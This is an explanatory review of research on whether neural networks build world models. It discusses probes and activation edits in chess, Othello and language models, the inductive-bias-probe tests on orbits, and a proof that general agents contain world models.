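Adam Karvonen reported in 2024 that a network trained on chess games had a representation of the board, and that editing this representation changed the network's moves. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks, some of them on Karvonen's collections of games. Attacks aimed at a probe that read the board from the network caused relatively few illegal moves, which led them to look more closely. They concluded that in most of their networks, the board read by the probe has no causal role in the choice of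 moves.

They first compared two gradients in each network, one for the probe's error about the board and one for the error in predicting the next token. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase an error. Using 10,000 games, they found that the average cosine distance between the two gradients (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them) ranged from 0.966 to 1.000. This corresponds to angles of 88 to 90 degrees, so a small change along one gradient has almost no effect on the other error.

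They also examined the illegal moves that the networks made when an attacker tried to mislead the probe. For networks trained on the three largest collections of games, only 2% to 19% of these moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. In the other cases, the activations contained enough information to rule out the move, but the network made it anyway. (These figures follow the caption of the paper's table. The text describes them the other way round, which would contradict its own argument.)

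Training the networks to report the board as well as predict moves did not make them harder to attack either. For next-token networks trained on ten million random games, it raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the strongest attacker still succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 97.2% without the extra training.

All these probes read the last layer, which limits what the results can show. By that point, the network has computed its move and only converts the activations into probabilities. Suppose the last layer of a five-square network contains three numbers: the token's square, whether L is legal and whether R is legal. The probe reads only the first number and the output uses only the other two, so their gradients are at right angles. But an earlier layer may have used the square to compute which moves are legal.

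Othello-GPT seems to work roughly this way. Its rules for legal moves are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, and the nonlinear probe's error rises from 1.7% to 4.6% at the final layer. So successful edits to a chess network's board representation at earlier layers would be compatible with the gradients Balogh and Jelasity measured. The extra training objective has the same limitation, because no later layer could use a better board representation at the end of the network.

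The illegal moves are harder to explain away because they did not fit the board that the probe could read. The networks either didn't use the board information or applied the rules to it incorrectly. But these moves came from games in which an attacker was looking for failures, so their share may be different in ordinary play. Editing the board representation in the middle layers of the same networks would show more directly how much their moves depend on it.

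### Swapping facts in language models

Researchers can run a similar test on a large language model by asking it a two-step question and replacing the intermediate answer. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the state to find the capital, although it may also have had a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

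Other edits to language models have failed. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. It tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages each, on four kinds of task about the form of an answer. In every size, a linear probe could read the target property almost perfectly after only 1,000 training steps. The largest model's output contained very little of this information at first, ranking a positive example above a negative one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It reached 91% only at the end of training.

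Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations at one point in the network and compared the effect with that of random edits of the same size. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the probe's direction had no more effect than the random edits. In four early cases, it pushed the model away from the right answer. It significantly helped in only one case, the largest model after 8,000 steps, and that effect was gone by 16,000 steps.

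The experiment gives little evidence that the representations become causal, although the paper's title says they become readable "before they become causal". With 48 comparisons and the threshold used, chance alone would produce about one positive result. The experiment does show that a nearly perfect probe can provide a direction that is useless for changing the output.

The models may still have used the information. These edits changed only one place, and in Othello-GPT, too, an edit has little effect unless it covers enough layers. The effects were also hard to measure in the largest models, where a typical random edit changed the answer score by about 0.03, more than any edit along the probe's direction did. The tasks concerned the form of an answer rather than the state of an environment, so they are only indirect evidence about world models. A probe that works after 1,000 steps may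 be picking up something in the wording of the prompt.

### Whether an edit lasts

Othello-GPT receives the complete list of moves at every turn, so it can always recompute the board from that list. In systems that instead predict the future by repeatedly using their own predictions as input, researchers can edit the state once and check whether later predictions continue from the edited state.

*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three systems that predict the next frame of a video game or simulated task from earlier frames and an action. These are world models in the fuller sense because they predict the effects of actions. The researchers let each system make four predictions, edited its activations during the fifth, then let it continue on its own for at least eight more steps. They compared it with an unedited copy that received the same actions and the same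 random noise.

The reference edit replaced the system's activations with those it would have computed from the real next frame. In the platform game CoinRun, this raised one system's accuracy about the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so about a third of the original 24-percentage-point gain remained.

The reference edit improved predictions on average over the eight later steps in all nine combinations of system and task. The later gain was smaller than the immediate one in six combinations and larger in the other three, so an edit can become more useful as the system builds on it.

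To find out what carried the effect forward, Yao and colleagues restored one part of each system to its unedited value and checked how much of the improvement disappeared. In DIAMOND, which generates each frame from the four before it, most of the effect depended on the newest frame. In DreamerV3, it depended on a memory that the system updates at every step. In STORM, it depended on both the current state and the record of earlier states.

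The reference edit is a less precise test than changing the owner of one disc, because it brings in everything about the real frame. It shows that the edited activations influence later predictions, but not that the system represents the terrain separately from the rest of the scene.

The researchers also tried ten methods that computed the edit without using the real frame, including two based on probes. These methods usually had much smaller effects than the reference edit. For DIAMOND in the game Crafter, reversing a probe improved the edited prediction by 0.9 points, compared with 15.2 for the reference edit. In 25 of 90 combinations, a method that helped on validation data made later predictions worse on test data.

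Some of these methods found a poor direction, while others made too small a change. On DreamerV3, an edit in one method's direction did harm, but an edit of the same size in the reference direction helped. A tester who had tried only that method might have concluded that the activations didn't matter. This is another reason for caution about the Pythia results, where every edit followed a probe's direction.

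### Interpreting an edit

An edit can change the output as predicted even if the network normally computes that output another way, because activations that never arise in normal use may trigger a part of the network that usually plays no role. The unreachable Othello boards help rule out the explanation that the network is recalling stored sequences because they are unfamiliar, but their unfamiliarity also makes them less representative of how the network normally plays.

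The tester can reduce the problem by using activations from another real input. On the five-square line, R L R ends on square 2 and R R R ends on square 4. Both sequences have three moves and end with R. The tester can run the network on R L R but replace its activations after the third move with those from R R R. If the network uses the square, it should then treat R R as an illegal continuation, since R R is legal from square 2 but not from square 4. The replacement activations also contain information about the route, so the tester should repeat the swap with other pairs of sequences that end on the same two squares.

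An edit can also fail to change behaviour even when the network uses the state. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit turned the disc back to its original colour. The network may have read information from earlier layers that the edit hadn't changed, or it may have had a second way to compute the same result. Researchers have seen language models compensate for damage in this way and call it self-repair. A tester can edit more layers or more than one copy of the state, but each added change makes the activations less natural.

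Edits often change the output only partly. The edit may be too weak, it may miss part of the representation, or a heuristic may produce some of the output. Trying different edit strengths can help separate these explanations. If the effect grows steadily until the output fits the new state, the first edits were probably too weak. If it levels off halfway, the network probably has another source for its answer, such as a heuristic, or the edited direction captures only part of the representation.

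Even an edit that works perfectly is evidence only about the outputs that the tester checks. Changing one disc in Othello-GPT's represented board correctly changes which moves it predicts as legal, and the same direction in its activations works across many different games. But the network's only task is to predict moves, so we can't learn from these edits whether it could use the same board representation to answer another kind of question.

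## Testing what carries over to new tasks and goals

Researchers test whether a trained network can use what it has learned beyond its original task by teaching it a new task from a few examples and checking how it handles cases the examples did not cover.

Suppose some squares on the five-square line are painted and the others are plain. A system that already predicts legal moves learns that the token is on a painted square after R and on a plain one after R R. If the system groups sequences by the state they lead to, it should answer "painted" for R R L, because R and R R L both end on square 2. If it groups them by how they begin, it may answer "plain", because R R L begins with R R.

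Both answers fit the two examples. Every learner has to go beyond its data, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no way of doing so is better than another when averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data. A learner can do better only by having an inductive bias that suits its environment. If a network has learned the five squares, its bias should be towards functions of the square.

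### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. Unlike other probes, it doesn't read activations.

The tester chooses a set of states and a function φ that gives the state for each input. The tester gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and draws a small set D of inputs with their labels. After fine-tuning a copy of the network on D, the tester records the copy's predictions, m_D(x), for other inputs. The tester then repeats this with new labels and a fresh copy. For the line and for Othello, Vafa and colleagues used 100 sets of 100 examples and compared predictions on 2,000 inputs.

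Two scores summarise the predictions. R-IB measures whether the network **respects** state, and D-IB whether it **distinguishes** states:

R-IB = E[1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

Here 1(·, ·) is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over pairs of inputs and over sets of labels. The scores measure agreement between predictions rather than accuracy, because the examples may leave out a state. Either label is then acceptable for that state, as long as every sequence that leads to it gets the same one.

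Suppose squares 1 to 5 get the labels 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. A learner that has seen an example of each square, and labels sequences only by the square they end on, gives the same label to all sequences that end on the same square, so its R-IB is 1. But four of the ten pairs of different squares share a label: 1 and 4, and any two of 2, 3 and 5. Over many random labellings, half of all pairs share a label on average, so even this perfect learner has a D-IB of 0.5.

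The paper therefore rescales its scores. The caption of its main table makes 1 the perfect score, while the appendix makes it 0. The appendix adds that large values mean a stronger bias towards the state, so the caption must be right. One rescaling that fits is to double D-IB and to stretch R-IB so that 0.5 becomes 0:

| How the learner labels sequences | R-IB, raw | D-IB, raw | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
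|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the square | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| All the same | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A high D-IB means nothing by itself, since random guessing achieves it too.

### Results on a line and in Othello

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on a line of five squares and on 20 million games of Othello. The line is the same as in the running example, except for an extra move that leaves the token in place. After training, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

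The table gives the rescaled R-IB before the slash and D-IB after it. The "untrained" networks learned the labels without first learning to predict moves.

| Network | Line, untrained | Line, trained | Othello, untrained | Othello, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 / 0.749 | 0.574 / 0.803 | 0.228 / 0.990 | 0.632 / 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 / 0.718 | 0.782 / 0.921 | 0.438 / 0.681 | 0.563 / 0.610 |
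| Transformer | 0.268 / 0.742 | 0.483 / 0.677 | 0.708 / 0.843 | 0.703 / 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 / 0.771 | 0.571 / 0.866 | 0.303 / 0.929 | 0.682 / 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 / 0.785 | 0.617 / 0.864 | 0.468 / 0.896 | 0.653 / 0.694 |

On the line, learning to predict moves raised every network's R-IB, so something about the squares carried over. The LSTM, which updates a memory after each move, came closest to a perfect score, and the transformer, which has no such memory, did worst. If the paper used the rescaling above, then when two sequences ended on the same square, the transformer gave them the same label about 74% of the time and the LSTM about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are low for an environment with only five states.

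In Othello, the trained transformer's R-IB of 0.703 was no better than the untrained one's 0.708. This is surprising because networks trained on random Othello games had near-perfect compression and distinction scores. Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board also changed its moves as predicted.

The untrained transformer's score may overstate how well it tracks the board. The test inputs were the beginnings of 210 openings, all made up of the same ten moves in different orders. The researchers chose them so that a network couldn't tell boards apart just by which moves a sequence contains, but this works only for complete openings. Shorter beginnings differ in which moves they contain, and those with the same moves usually lead to the same board. A network that largely ignored the order of moves could therefore score well without tracking any discs.

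The trained transformer's scores changed with the number of labelled examples in a way that is better evidence of a problem. With 10 examples, its R-IB was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363, so it gave most inputs the same label. With 500, its R-IB fell to 0.578 and its D-IB rose to 0.853. A learner that based its labels on the board would distinguish more boards as it saw more examples, but it would not start giving different labels to sequences that lead to the same board.

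### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If these networks don't rely on the state of the board, they may rely on something coarser. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the complete Othello board. It often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones, so the network had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

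To test this more generally, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal next moves and pairs with different ones. On the five-square line, a learner that used only the end rule would score 0 for any two of squares 2, 3 and 4, and 1 for all other pairs.

| Trained network | Line, same legal moves | Line, different legal moves | Othello, same | Othello, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
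| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |

In both environments, all five networks had lower scores for states with the same legal moves. They were still far from the end rule, especially on the line.

Distance along the line could also explain the gap. Squares 2, 3 and 4 are 1.3 moves apart on average, while the other pairs are 2.3 moves apart. A network that tended to confuse nearby squares would therefore show the same gap even if legal moves played no part. A tester could compare the pair 2 and 4 with the pair 1 and 3. Both pairs are two moves apart, but only 2 and 4 have the same legal moves.

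### New questions about the board

Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to answer three questions about an Othello board: whether black or white has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and how black stands on the edge squares. Every network did better on all three questions if it had first learned to predict moves. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first question and from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second. So the transformer's knowledge about the board did carry over, even though its R-IB had not improved.

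The paper reports that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on the new questions. It combines the scores into a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and gives this ratio's correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for the three questions, but omits their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the paper's tables, with trained and untrained networks together, gives almost the same numbers with a minus sign, which means the networks with a higher ratio did worse.

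Much of this comes from the untrained RNN, which labelled Othello sequences almost at random. Its D-IB of 0.990 makes the ratio's denominator close to zero, so it gets by far the highest ratio of the ten networks. R-IB alone rises with accuracy, with correlations of about 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77. The link the paper claims may well exist, but ten networks and a ratio that random guessing can inflate are weak evidence for it.

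*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta and Leslie, 2025) offers better support. Gupta and Leslie trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes, and trained some of them to predict the cube's state as well. The extra training made the state easier to read with probes and easier to edit. Networks with better representations then gained more from reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. However, the reinforcement learning used the same puzzle, so this is evidence about improving at a task rather than about answering a new kind of question.

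### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The inductive bias probe is best known for its use on planetary orbits. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, and his laws also apply to problems beyond planetary motion. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits as Kepler did has also found Newton's law.

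They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of these bodies every week in half the sequences and every six months in the others. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

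For this environment, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Since these are continuous, the researchers replaced the random labels with random linear functions of the state, and replaced agreement between predictions with

I(x, x′) = −E[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]

This quantity is close to zero when the network makes similar predictions for two inputs. They compared it with the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The transformer often made different predictions for nearly identical states and similar predictions for very different ones.

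They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet of our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values. Its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The true law is

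F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of an oracle that received the true state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because all five samples came from the predictions of a single fine-tuned network on one test set. If those predictions follow no short formula, the search may return a different poor fit for each random sample. The oracle shows that the search works on good predictions, but not how stable it is on bad ones. The failure to predict forces is much clearer evidence than the five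 laws.

They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit of 450 points, with the strength of the force at ten of them. They did not tell the models that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor, but newer models have since replaced all three.

### A reply from the design of the network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the transformer's design and the form of its data explain much of this failure. It identifies three problems.

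One factor is how the transformer receives positions. The original study cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Before training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two random words, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the original network's token representations and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

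In small experiments with a point that oscillates along a line, they found that the quality of this map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Fewer bins give a better map but less precise positions.

They call the poor map a "deal breaker" because a network can't work out forces without first working out distances. But the probe read only the representations that enter the network. Later layers may recover positions more precisely, and it is hard to see how the network could predict orbits so well if none did.

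The bins aren't necessary if the network receives the coordinates as numbers. But small errors then build up when the network uses its own predictions as input, and the simulated planet soon falls into its star or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

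Even these networks did not represent forces precisely. That took a change in how far back the network could look.

### Kepler-like and Newton-like solutions

Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from its last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t)

The first two terms repeat the planet's last step in a straight line. The last term bends the path towards the star, and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network with a long record of positions could instead work out the ellipse from all of them and continue along it.

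Liu and colleagues trained networks that took different numbers of past positions as input, then used linear probes to look for forces and for measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width.

| Positions the network can see | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network learned a Newton-like solution when given two positions and a Kepler-like one when given 100, with a gradual change in between. The Kepler-like network made more accurate predictions, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction would therefore not, by itself, lead a network with a long memory to learn a force-based solution.

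The R² of 0.999 for forces is less impressive than it looks. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the two positions the network receives and the one it predicts. If the network predicts well and its activations contain all three positions, a linear probe can find the components of the force even if the network never represents force itself. This falls short of what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call an emergent world model, because the components follow almost directly from the network's inputs and its prediction. The strength of the force is a better test because it isn't a linear function of the positions, and the probes found it too.

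Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the original test, which would have meant fine-tuning the Newton-like network on new tasks. They used only a single planet, a single time step and a star of fixed mass. Nobody has shown that the Newton-like network would extrapolate by state where the original network did not.

### Does a correct predictor need forces?

Both solutions keep track of the state. A planet's position and velocity, together with the mass of its star, determine the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and the reverse calculation also works. The original study generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, and the planets did not pull on each other. An ellipse therefore fully describes everything the network had to predict.

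For some of the sequences, an ellipse is also the more practical description. In six months, a planet like Earth moves to the opposite side of its star. The force at the start is little help in predicting where the planet will be by then, unless the network works through many smaller steps.

A poor prediction of the force's strength may also reflect missing information about the planet's mass. The strength depends on this mass, but in the simulations the mass was at most 0.2% of the star's, so it had almost no effect on the orbit and can't be worked out from the planet's positions. The oracle received the mass directly, while the transformer could only infer it from two labelled points per test sequence in the fine-tuning data.

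This can't be the whole explanation. For the planets of our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that mass didn't matter, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly affects the other. Symbolic regression again gave the wrong law, m₁ / exp(r).

A system can predict these orbits correctly without representing forces. It would need forces, or something equivalent, to predict what happens if a rocket fires or a second star passes by, but the training data contained no such events. The orbit study is good evidence that accurate prediction did not make Newton's law easy to learn from a few examples, but much weaker evidence that the network had no coherent model of the orbits.

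### Revealing a model or overwriting it

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so a bad result could mean either that the network had no suitable model or that fine-tuning damaged the one it had. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared a fine-tuned network with a linear probe on a network whose weights stayed fixed. They tested both on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range.

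| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the fixed network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, while the star's mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. A network trained on such data can reduce its errors with shortcuts that fail for stars of other masses.

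The gap between 0.91 and 0.05 probably overstates the damage. The linear probe seems to have learned from the varied original training data, while the fine-tuned network saw only one kind of star. The researchers also chose which layer to probe based on results from the same 50 test sets. But narrow data can't explain the failure to recover Newton's law in the larger experiment by Vafa and colleagues, which used thousands of stars with different masses.

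Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions produced a formula that was only partly right. It contained a 1/r² term, but added it to another expression instead of multiplying it by the masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was beforehand. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulation of exploding stars. The networks predicted the next state badly, and linear probes for the total energy were off by about 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced this error to 18%, so the network must have learned most of what it needed from the fine-tuning examples.

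Other researchers doubt that fine-tuning changes a network so much. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that it only puts "thin wrappers" around what the network has already learned. How much it changes probably depends on the amount and variety of the new data. A tester can check by using the same labelled examples to fine-tune the whole network, train a linear probe on the frozen network, and train an untrained copy from scratch, then comparing the results.

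Even if the original network did represent forces, the results of Vafa and colleagues matter in practice, because people often fine-tune pretrained networks before using them. A representation that disappears as soon as the network learns a related task isn't much use for that task. But losing the representation is a fault in how the network learns, and doesn't prove that the representation was never there.

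### A proof about agents with many goals

A system can also show that its knowledge carries over by reaching new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach enough different goals must have learned how its actions change the environment, which is a world model in the fuller sense.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the effects of actions don't change over time. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. A goal can be a series of subgoals, such as going to square 2, then moving right, then returning. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals it contains.

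For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

The tester learns the effects of actions by offering the agent choices. Suppose that R from square 2 leads to square 3 only 80% of the time, and otherwise leaves the token in place. The token starts on square 2, and the agent will have to try R from there ten times, returning after each success. It can satisfy the goal in either of two ways:

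- begin with L, then reach square 3 on more than k of the ten tries
- begin with R, then reach square 3 on at most k of them.

The agent's first move shows which option it has chosen. If k is 7, the best option is L, because the probability of more than seven successes is 68%. If k is 8, the best option is R, because the probability of more than eight is only 38%. An ideal agent therefore switches from L to R at k = 8, from which the tester can infer that the probability of reaching square 3 is about 8/10. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the tester a complete model of the environment without looking at the agent's activations.

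If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten tries correspond to a goal of depth 21, so for P = 0.8 and an ideal agent, the bound is 0.13. With 1,000 tries, it falls to 0.013. An agent half as successful as the best one (δ = 0.5) has a bound about 1.4 times as large. The bound is zero when an action's effect is certain. The bound gives little information about rare outcomes. If P is 0.01, ten tries give a bound of 0.03, three times the probability itself, so an agent may be competent without having learned about unlikely events.

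An agent can be competent at a narrow task without learning any of this. An agent whose only goal is to reach square 5 can always choose R, and its choices contain no information about L or which square it is on. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perform perfectly on every goal it must achieve with its next action, even if its choices give no information about the probabilities. It only has to know which action is best. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be equally good, whatever those effects were.

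The researchers tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the conditions of the proof. But the researchers had built an explicit model into these agents for planning, so the experiment shows that one can recover a model from an agent's choices but doesn't show that agents without a built-in model develop one.

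The proof shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not how the agent stores that information or whether it uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the conditions, though it would be feasible only in the smallest environments. Researchers need probes and edits to test whether a real agent has an integrated representation.

The proof also assumes that the agent sees the current state. On the five-square line, this means the agent is told which square it is on, whereas the networks that predict moves have to infer it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and to agents that can reach a smaller range of goals.
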